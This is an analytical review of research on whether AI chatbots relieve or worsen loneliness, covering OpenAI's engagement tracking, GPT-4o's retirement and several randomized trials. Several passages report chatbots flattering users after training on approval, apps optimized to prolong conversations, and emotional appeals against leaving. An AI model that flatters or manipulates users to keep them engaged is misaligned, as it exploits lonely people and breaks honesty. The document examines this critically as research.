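In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. It prefers to judge success by whether users accomplish what they came to do, and says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a good sign. It also acknowledges tracking whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that the product is useful. Engagement includes how often people use a product as well as how long they use it, so OpenAI is disclaiming one kind of engagement while tracking another. Chai's results suggest that the choice of replies can strongly affect how often people return.

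Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that the company places great weight on return visits. According to the Journal story that Low reproduces, internal dashboards tracked how much GPT-4o added to the number of daily users, and managers praised those figures at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model called the increase from training on user signals a "'wow' bump". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

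Much of this comes from unnamed employees, but two newspapers reported it separately, and OpenAI confirms that it monitors return visits. The evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval and considered return visits when deciding which version to release. It does not show that OpenAI put return visits or minutes of use into the training reward. A company can also gain daily users by making its chatbot faster or more accurate.

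The flattery in the April update therefore looks like a side effect of training on approval. Chai, by contrast, set out to keep people talking and coming back, as do companion apps that use emotional appeals to stop users from leaving. The release of HH falls somewhere between a side effect and a deliberate choice, because OpenAI did not set out to make a flattering model but trusted favourable user data over its own testers' doubts.

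If flattery is only a side effect, engineers can give approval less weight and test for sycophancy, as OpenAI says it has done. If the company also wants more daily users, those fixes may conflict with its targets. Turley described such a conflict in his October announcement, writing that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals", apparently believing that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

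Commercial pressure can also delay safeguards. After an early study found the worst average outcomes among the heaviest users, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and that the idea stalled for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025. Platformer describes a lasting tension, because the company is trying to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users while building products that people in general feel unable to do without.

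### When users lost GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Platformer reports that OpenAI removed the old model immediately and that many users were furious. One told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

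The reprieve lasted six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also removing the model because its potential for harm had proved difficult to contain. Some business customers kept access in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

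Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, while the Journal thought it could be hundreds of thousands. Both figures probably understate GPT-4o's appeal, since users had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model again for every new chat. To Vima reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona, Jayce, had made her more confident. She feared that losing the model could lead some users to suicide.

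Some of these users were clearly distressed at losing the chatbot, which is one sign of emotional dependence. However, people also protest when a company removes a tool they need for work, and those who sign petitions are likely to be among the most attached users. The protests are also weak evidence about whether GPT-4o had displaced anyone's friends. Like a deactivation experiment, the retirement cut people off from a technology, but OpenAI removed the model from everyone, so no randomly chosen group kept it for comparison.

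OpenAI says that feedback from the users who complained shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Users can now deliberately choose a friendlier manner, rather than the company giving everyone a flattering default. But people who are already attached to the chatbot may be among the most likely to choose the warmest setting.

### How OpenAI measures emotional reliance

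OpenAI published its first estimates of emotional reliance in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

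Because the behaviour is rare, even a small error rate could distort that estimate. Suppose that only 0.05% of users were really attached, and that OpenAI's system detected all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. It would flag 0.15% of users, and two-thirds of those would be mistakes. The system could also miss people who rely on ChatGPT heavily but never write about it. OpenAI acknowledges both kinds of error and warns that its figures may change considerably as its methods improve.

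The company also tests how its models reply to users who seem too attached. If someone writes that they prefer talking to AI, the model should be friendly but encourage contact with other people. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, automated graders judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines 97% of the time, up from 50% for the August version. Mental health clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The two results are not directly comparable because they use different baselines. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements across the sensitive topics they reviewed, which leaves room for dispute about what a good reply is.

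OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. According to OpenAI, the tests in its GPT-5 safety documentation use language models to check whether a reply breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. GPT-5.1 went through such tests in November 2025, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in the company's alignment tests does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to tests of emotional reliance.

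These tests grade the chatbot's replies but do not track what happens to the user. A chatbot might sensibly encourage someone every evening to call a friend, and the person might never call. Single replies can also look fine when the overall pattern is harmful. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, although her team had found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 also responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI has since begun developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

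## Trials that assigned people to talk to a chatbot: Harvard, British Columbia and France

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot, for 15 minutes to four weeks, to test whether it makes them more or less lonely. People felt less lonely immediately after a conversation, but two or three weeks of daily conversations made no detectable difference. In the largest and longest trial, which ran for four weeks in France, loneliness rose.

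### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, took up the subject after Replika's chief executive and investors told him that the app made its users less lonely. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues first trained a language model to recognise mentions of loneliness and ran it on App Store reviews. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's 14,440 reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's 8,627. Replika's reviewers gave it 4.73 stars on average if they mentioned loneliness and 3.96 if they did not. These ratings are weak evidence of a benefit, because people whom the app made lonelier may have deleted it without writing a review. The researchers acknowledge that lonely people may also give higher ratings in general.

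The team also analysed 3,201 conversations from Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008. Users expressed loneliness in about 5% of them, and those conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. If other apps are similar, a company that trains its chatbot to lengthen conversations, as Chai did, will learn disproportionately from its lonely users.

None of this shows that chatbots change how lonely people feel, so De Freitas and colleagues followed the review analysis with four experiments. Both appear in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Journal of Consumer Research, 2026). For the first experiment, in April 2023, the team recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, using YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. A fifth group talked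 to the same chatbot after being told that it was a person. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, with instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative. Before and after the 15 minutes, participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment, on a scale up to 100.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
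| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Over 15 minutes, the chatbot reduced loneliness by 0.25 SD and the human partner by 0.24 SD. Loneliness fell about half as much after watching YouTube, and that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that a chatbot beats sitting in silence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats watching videos. But silence is a weak comparison, because it made people lonelier and few people alone at home would choose it over their phone.

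The groups were small because the researchers excluded 305 people for failing a comprehension check. Most of them failed because of one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included everyone. Only 37% of the people who were meant to think the chatbot was human believed it, and the researchers analysed only those. This is a more serious problem, because the people who believed it may have been having better conversations than those who didn't, which would exaggerate the fall in loneliness.

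Participants had also predicted how they would feel. Those who talked to the chatbot felt less lonely and disconnected afterwards than they had expected, scoring 34.5 on a combined measure rather than the 43.6 they predicted. Americans who tell pollsters that chatbots hurt lonely people may be making a similar mistake about the immediate effect, although the polls cover much more than the effects of a 15-minute conversation.

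### The same chatbot every day for a week

Fifteen minutes is too short to show whether the novelty wears off. In April 2024 De Freitas and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment with a better chatbot, which used GPT-4, remembered details from earlier conversations, and messaged anyone who went quiet for two minutes. One group talked to it for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after. The control group only rated their loneliness, once a day. The analysis covered the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

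On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. The drop was largest on the first day, then stayed roughly the same size for the rest of the week. After their conversations, chatbot users were about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group, though the difference was clearly significant on only four of the seven days.

The relief did not build up over the week either. If each conversation had left people slightly less lonely the next day, the gap between the groups should have widened, but it did not. Loneliness declined gradually in both groups, including the one that never saw the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that being asked every day how they felt may have struck participants as caring. They write in their summary that the chatbot "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". That is accurate if it means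 that people felt better after each of the seven conversations, but the experiment does not show that the conversations left them less lonely the next morning.

More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because a daily session took about 20 minutes and the control survey took less than two. People who got nothing out of the conversations had more reason to quit, and the averages exclude those who did.

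Another worry is that participants who answer the same questions before and after a chat can guess that the researchers hope for an improvement. The last experiment in the series reduced this problem by measuring loneliness only once, after the conversation, and still found that the chatbot helped.

### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues thought that chatbots relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, which means believing that someone has understood their thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. Replika advertises that it will make users "feel HEARD". Of the Replika reviews that mention loneliness, 22% also mention feeling heard, compared with 6.5% of all Replika reviews.

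To test the idea, the team compared a caring companion with an AI assistant that showed no empathy and a bot that could do only basic tasks. Participants rated how heard they felt and how well the bot had performed. The team then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in loneliness between the groups these ratings could explain. Both helped explain the difference, but feeling heard explained more of it. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that empathetic chatbots significantly eased loneliness, "at least for a short time".

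The experiment gives stronger evidence about the chatbots' effect on loneliness than about the reason for it, because it randomized which bot people talked to, not how heard they felt. Someone whose loneliness had eased for another reason, such as an entertaining conversation, might then have credited the bot with listening well. If feeling heard is what matters, a chatbot that expresses more empathy than a human partner should relieve loneliness at least as well as the human does. A trial in Canada created the conditions to test this.

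### Two weeks with Sam or a stranger

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 students, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The students were in their first semester at university, when many have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with Sam, a bot designed to act like an ideal friend by listening, validating feelings and checking in. The control group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All three groups used the messaging app Discord, so the human partner and the bot appeared in the same kind of window.

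The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15. Only those who had texted another student were less lonely than at the start. They also felt less isolated than the journal writers, PsyPost reports, while Sam's users ended up as lonely as the journal writers. Sam's users reported fewer negative feelings after a chat than the journal writers did after writing, but these improvements in mood did not reduce their loneliness over the two weeks. This is consistent with the Harvard experiment, where the benefit did not build up either.

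Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but this was not enough to make it more effective than they were. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students were more likely to answer a person's empathy than Sam's with empathy of their own, and Li thinks this exchange makes people feel that they matter. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers observed the difference in replies but did not vary it. The findings also do not refute De Freitas and colleagues, who measured whether people felt heard, not how much empathy the chatbot expressed.

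A chatbot could act as though it needed support. When Cleverbot wrote "But I need you", one user in the Harvard data replied that no one had ever needed them. Such a message might give the user the feeling that Li describes, but it would be false and could make the user feel guilty about leaving.

The human partners also had the advantage of being potential friends, since a fellow first-year may live nearby and know the same lecturers. When the study ended, students paired with another person were the most likely to continue, followed by Sam's users and then the journal writers. The 15-minute Harvard experiment could not measure this benefit, because it paired strangers who had no reason to expect to talk again. That could explain why human and chatbot partners did equally well at Harvard but not in the trial with first-year students.

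Li and colleagues' results favour introducing students to each other over giving them a chatbot, but they are not evidence that Sam did harm. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC News that students have many opportunities to socialise, and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as elderly adults.

### Three weeks with Replika

Unlike Sam, which was a research tool, Replika is a commercial product that users have long formed attachments to. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 Americans to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days chatting with Replika or playing text-based word games. Participants were 34 years old on average and earned $110 for completing the study. They filled in the full 20-statement UCLA scale and a questionnaire on social health four times during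 the three weeks. The questionnaire included items such as "I feel I belong in my community".

Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who most wanted company at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to the chatbot, such as consciousness and feelings. Those who did so also reported that talking to it had affected their social lives more. The researchers consider this possibly concerning, since a chatbot may have the most effect on the relationships of people who most need company.

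The finding is hard to interpret as a warning because of how the researchers measured impact. Participants rated the effect on their social interactions, and on their relationships with family and friends, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The main analysis used only the distance from 4, so a high score means that the person noticed a large effect, whether good or bad. Someone who answered 6 to both questions because the chatbot had helped would get the same score, 2, as someone who answered 2 to both because it had done harm. Participants were also not randomly assigned to see the chatbot as human, so some other trait, such as a vivid imagination, might explain both that perception and the impact they reported.

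*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports whether people kept going once payment stopped. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots hook nearly everyone who tries them, but emotional dependence in one user in a hundred would probably go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

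### Four weeks of daily conversations in France

The trials described so far enrolled between 183 and about 1,100 people. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, the economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) recruited 12,365 French adults and asked half of them to talk to an AI about their personal lives every day for 28 days, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

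According to the instructions in the trial's *Questionnaire*, participants could choose any assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral's, and talk for any length of time about their day, feelings, goals or worries. The researchers never saw the conversations and asked only how many days people had held one. The control group used AI as usual and kept the same kind of daily record of any personal conversations. Record-keeping therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups, though it may have made some controls more aware of their habits.

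Before collecting the data, the economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik published *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), which set out the competing outcomes they thought possible. Daily conversations with the AI might help people put their concerns into words and feel supported, or might encourage them to brood. People who coped better might see more of their friends, or the AI might take the friends' place. Publishing these possibilities and the planned outcome measures beforehand made it harder to pick out a convenient result later.

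People assigned to talk to a chatbot became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time with friends and family in person. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant. If these ratings are honest, a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval could receive good feedback from people who were becoming lonelier.

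Only the direction of these effects is known. Fréget and colleagues' summary reports an increase in loneliness without giving its size, and a trial this large can detect changes too small for any individual to notice. In the trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned for about 4,000 people in each group at the end, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. With the spread of scores that Hughes and colleagues found among older Americans, that is 0.08 points on the three-question loneliness scale. The average would rise by that much if only 8 people in every 100 moved one answer up a step, say from "hardly ever" to "some of the time". The true effect could be about that small or several times larger.

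The measured effect also depends on how many people followed the instructions, because the trial compared everyone assigned to the conversations with everyone in the control group, whether or not they complied. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the effect. For example, if the average effect was 0.06 SD, but the instructions led only half the group to start talking to an AI and the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who started would be 0.12 SD. The summary says that personal use of AI rose substantially, but not by how much.

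Dropout could also distort the result, for example if cheerful people were more likely than lonely people to give up on the daily conversations. The researchers expected to lose 20% of participants. A pilot study with 1,000 people found no difference in dropout between the groups, but the team planned to check again in the main trial and calculate how far unequal dropout could have shifted the results.

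Some users may have counted the chatbot as company when they answered, which would have lowered their loneliness scores. The scores rose anyway, which makes the finding more credible. People who believe that confiding in a machine is unhealthy might have given gloomier answers, but that belief would less obviously lead them to report more dinners alone. The French result is also consistent with the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

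Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, and leave a person less inclined to go out or call someone. This would explain how a chat of a few minutes could lead to an extra dinner alone without taking up the evening, but the trial did not test it. Participants did report how far the AI had taken their side in conflicts with people close to them, a bias that the plan lists as one way AI might damage relationships. Their answers can show whether people who noticed more bias also fared worse, but not whether the bias was responsible, because people with worse conflicts at home may both see more bias and be lonelier.

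### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because a finding of "no effect" in the smaller trials does not rule out a small effect. A trial with n people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) SDs. If Li and colleagues' 296 students were divided equally into three groups, each had about 99, and the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect was 0.40 SD. For Guingrich and Graziano, with about 92 people in each group, it was 0.41 SD. Taking people's initial scores into account would lower both figures somewhat. Even so, either trial would probably have missed a rise or fall in loneliness of 0.1 SD, which the French trial could easily have detected.

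The Harvard experiments asked people how lonely they felt at that moment, while the French trial's final survey asked about the previous two weeks. Suppose a conversation lowers loneliness by 0.20 SD, as in the week-long experiment, and the relief lasts an hour. Average loneliness over 16 waking hours would then fall by 0.0125 SD, which even the French trial was too small to detect. So a chatbot can reliably comfort people for an hour without changing how they answer a question about the past two weeks. If it also makes them slightly less likely to call a friend, the overall effect could be harmful even though every conversation helps.

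The trials differ in their participants, chatbots and comparison groups as well as their length, so they cannot show that chatbots help for a day, do nothing for a fortnight and do harm after a month. At least one longer study contradicts that pattern. Hedrih (2025) describes research on Chinese students with severe loneliness, who were less lonely after one, three and five months of using Replika. Their loneliness fell further than that of students who relied on standard psychological support activities. Unless the students were randomly assigned, the two groups may have differed from the start. The result may also reflect how lonely the students were, since severely lonely people have more room to improve than the general population and less time with friends to lose. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people who were more and less lonely at the outset, which would help to test this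 explanation.

The results also depend on the comparison group. A chatbot looks good compared with 15 minutes of silence and poor compared with a fellow student. The French trial compared daily AI conversations with life as usual, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to recommend them but less useful for working out what caused the harm. Participants had to examine their personal lives every day for four weeks, and some might have become gloomier doing that with pen and paper. A third group keeping a diary would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the introspection. Li and colleagues did include a journal, but writing one sentence a day involves far less brooding than a conversation about one's worries.

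The chatbots differed too. De Freitas and colleagues instructed theirs to be caring, and the University of Pennsylvania researchers who helped build Sam drew on the science of relationships. The French participants' options were mostly general-purpose assistants, whose makers train them partly on users' approval. An assistant that readily agrees that a sister or a boss is in the wrong could plausibly do harm that a carefully designed companion would avoid. However, Replika, also a commercial product, had no detectable effect in either direction. Isolating the effects of design requires assigning people to different versions of the same chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did in Britain.

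Finally, all these participants talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Someone who opens a companion app after an argument may get more out of it than a person meeting a daily quota. The French participants had to find something personal to discuss even on days when nothing was troubling them. But people who choose a chatbot for themselves can spend hours on it, and the few who become dependent will be among them. The French trial is therefore good evidence against advising the general public to confide in an AI every day, but much weaker evidence about people who already do so by choice.

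## ChatGPT: four weeks of use, and two weeks without it

In one experiment, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI gave people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot every day for four weeks. In another, a team led from Stanford University paid regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks. The well-known claim that heavy ChatGPT users are lonelier comes from the MIT trial, but it rests only on a correlation. The Stanford trial gives experimental evidence, though not strong, that ordinary, mostly practical use makes people slightly lonelier.

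### Three modes and three kinds of conversation

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, enrolled 2,539 people. The 981 who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chat mode and topic. Some participants could only type, while others could speak to a version with either a neutral voice, which was professional and emotionally distant, or an engaging voice, which was warmer than ChatGPT's usual manner. Some received a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as how to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

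Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the trial than at the start, but reported less contact with other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it. In the week-long Harvard experiment, loneliness fell even among people who never used the chatbot. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, acknowledge that the trial needed a group without AI.

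The first version of the results reported differences between the nine groups. According to Phang and colleagues' summary, among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those who used either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. People who had personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than people who had open-ended ones. People who used the neutral voice for a long time had less contact with others, and more trouble controlling their use, than people who typed.

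However, the same team's revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effect of mode or conversation type on loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence or problematic use.

The first version already gave grounds for doubt. When Fang and colleagues followed each person's scores over the weeks, they found no effect of mode or topic. The analysis that did find effects has 4,896 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly below the number of independent observations. But there were only 981 participants, and five times 981 is 4,905. The calculation therefore appears to have counted each participant about five times, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

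Comparing people with equal usage also undoes some of the randomisation. The study assigned the engaging voice at random, but participants chose how long to talk to it, and the voice may have influenced that choice. The group with the engaging voice and no set topic had more people in the heaviest tenth of users than any other group. If that voice drew lonely people into longer conversations, people who spoke for ten minutes a day were no longer comparable to people who typed for ten minutes a day.

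The trial could have missed a small effect of mode. With about 327 people per mode, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for starting scores. The comparison also could not show whether all nine versions made people lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount.

### Why heavy users were lonelier

The revised version keeps one finding, that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had. News outlets reported this link in March 2025. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists Gizmodo's "Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds" among the coverage, a headline that suggests the chatbots were to blame.

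The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and let them continue for as long as they wanted, so nobody was assigned to heavy use. Most did little more than the minimum, and the average was 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, compared with an average of 93 for Character.AI's users.

One explanation is that less sociable people chose to use ChatGPT more. Phang and colleagues found some sign of this, with a correlation of −0.09 between initial social contact and later usage. That accounts for less than 1% of the variation in usage, so it cannot explain much. Usage correlated more strongly with the change in social contact, at −0.22. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for starting scores, which removes at least part of the initial difference between heavy and light users.

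Events during the month are harder to rule out. Suppose ChatGPT has no effect on 100 participants, but ten of them split up with a partner and each becomes lonelier by half a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Five of the ten start confiding in the chatbot and end up among the ten heaviest users. Loneliness then rises by an average of 0.25 points in the heaviest tenth and by 0.03 points among the other 90. Adjusting for starting scores would not remove this difference, because it arose after the start.

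OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the joint announcement of the research, describes the correlations as "not causal". Researchers could test for a causal effect by randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT for five or thirty minutes a day.

The technology news site 404 Media describes a longer study with the same difficulty. The laboratory that ran the Canadian trial of first-year students surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and linked higher chatbot use to higher loneliness.

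### OpenAI's analysis of everyday conversations

Alongside the trial, OpenAI studied everyday ChatGPT use, mainly from late 2024. OpenAI says it analysed nearly 40 million interactions. Phang and colleagues describe roughly 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations, so OpenAI seems to have counted each conversation about a dozen times.

To protect users' privacy, the company had a language model read the conversations instead of its staff. The model first answered broad questions, such as whether a conversation suggested loneliness or possible dependence. After a yes, it checked for related details, such as whether the user had expressed affection or ChatGPT had used a pet name. The model could make mistakes, and the researchers treat its answers as describing general patterns rather than precisely judging any one conversation.

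Most conversations contained no emotional signs of this kind. The team looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, each of whom had ranked among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day. Even in this group, most people showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed some of the signs in more than half of their conversations. Averages across all users would hide any harm to these people, much as good average ratings hid bad advice to 2% of the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

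The data also show how self-selection can mislead people about whether talking aloud makes users attached to ChatGPT. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when access to voice was assigned at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that it led to more emotional conversations. They infer that people who want such conversations tend to choose voice.

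OpenAI's analysis could detect lonely language, but it did not measure whether users became lonelier. It also predates the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, so it cannot show how people responded to that version.

### Blocking AI assistants for two weeks

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment with 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 participants to give them up for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day.

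A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from other devices. It could not detect someone using a different assistant on a phone, so the researchers also asked people whether they had broken the rules. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had complied fully.

These participants turned to AI mainly for productivity rather than company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, also stresses that most used AI mainly for everyday work tasks.

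The table shows how much the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | 0.053 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 SD | 0.077 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD | 0.576 |
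| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD | 0.016 |

Neither mood nor broader well-being changed significantly. This does not conflict with the Facebook experiment, where deactivation improved mood by 0.060 SD, because a trial of 625 people would probably miss an effect that small.

The average difference in time spent socialising between the groups was not significant, but the gap widened significantly over the fortnight. The evidence is therefore less uniform than Zhao and colleagues suggest in their summary of the results, where they write that the break significantly increased socialising time. The number of people participants reported interacting with each day rose more clearly.

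### How large the effect is

In the MIT trial, Fang and colleagues found that loneliness scores at the start averaged 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with an SD of 0.77. If the Stanford participants' scores varied as much, 0.10 SD is about 0.08 points on that scale, or 1.5 points on the full UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80. Moving one or two of the 20 answers down a step, for example from "often" to "sometimes", would improve someone's score by about that much. On the same assumption, the later difference of 0.16 SD is about 2.5 points on the full scale.

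The estimate is also imprecise. If the break had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. Assuming the usual two-sided test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to be exaggerated, because smaller ones would not have reached significance.

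Zhao and colleagues also changed their main analysis. They had planned to compare scores at the end of the break, adjusted for scores at the start, but instead used all the surveys taken along the way. When they compared only the final scores, with a correction for dropout, the estimates were similar in size and direction. The change probably did not produce the effect, though it may have helped the result reach statistical significance.

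The rise from 0.10 to 0.16 SD does not show that the benefit grew after people returned to AI. The difference is well within the margin of error. Also, the first figure averages the surveys during the break, while the second comes from a single later survey with fewer people.

### Asking a colleague instead of a chatbot

Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical use of AI can displace human contact even when people aren't seeking the chatbot's company. Someone who needs a recipe might ask a relative, and someone stuck on a project might talk it through with a colleague. These exchanges also help to maintain the relationship. If people ask ChatGPT instead, they can get an answer at any hour without the awkwardness of imposing on anyone, but they don't have the conversation with the relative or colleague.

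If practical displacement is the right explanation, even a chatbot with a cold manner could make people lonelier. That would fit the MIT trial, which did not find an effect of voice or topic. It could also help explain why the effect has the same direction as in the French trial, although the French participants talked to AI about their personal lives. Shi and colleagues give a different account, in which people gradually come to confide in a chatbot instead of a friend.

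AI could also increase socialising by helping people finish work faster, which would leave more time for friends. In that case, a break from AI should reduce socialising. The Stanford participants socialised more during the break, and their working hours did not detectably rise. But they may have completed less work in those hours, since the researchers measured time and types of work rather than output.

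The participants' own accounts only modestly support the idea that they replaced ChatGPT with people. In written answers at the end, 41.5% of the two-week group described better social interactions, 42.3% noticed little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. If they alone accounted for the average fall in loneliness of 0.10 SD, they would have had to become about 1.3 SD less lonely on average (0.10 ÷ 0.077). That is roughly a full step down on every questionnaire answer, which is implausible in two weeks.

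Others may have asked people for help without mentioning it, and 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general. This analysis does not include the one-day group's answers, so it is also unclear how many people would have reported a better fortnight anyway.

Zhao and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect might have come through changes in people's social lives. The method combines the effect of the break on socialising after one week with the association between socialising and loneliness at the end. The estimated fall in loneliness through time spent socialising was 0.025 SD (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.057), and through satisfaction with social interactions it was 0.054 SD (0.010 to 0.104). The two figures come from separate models and may overlap, so they should not be added.

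This analysis is exploratory and has the same weakness as the Harvard analysis of feeling heard, since the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to socialise. The larger estimate is also partly circular, because being dissatisfied with one's relationships is much of what loneliness means.

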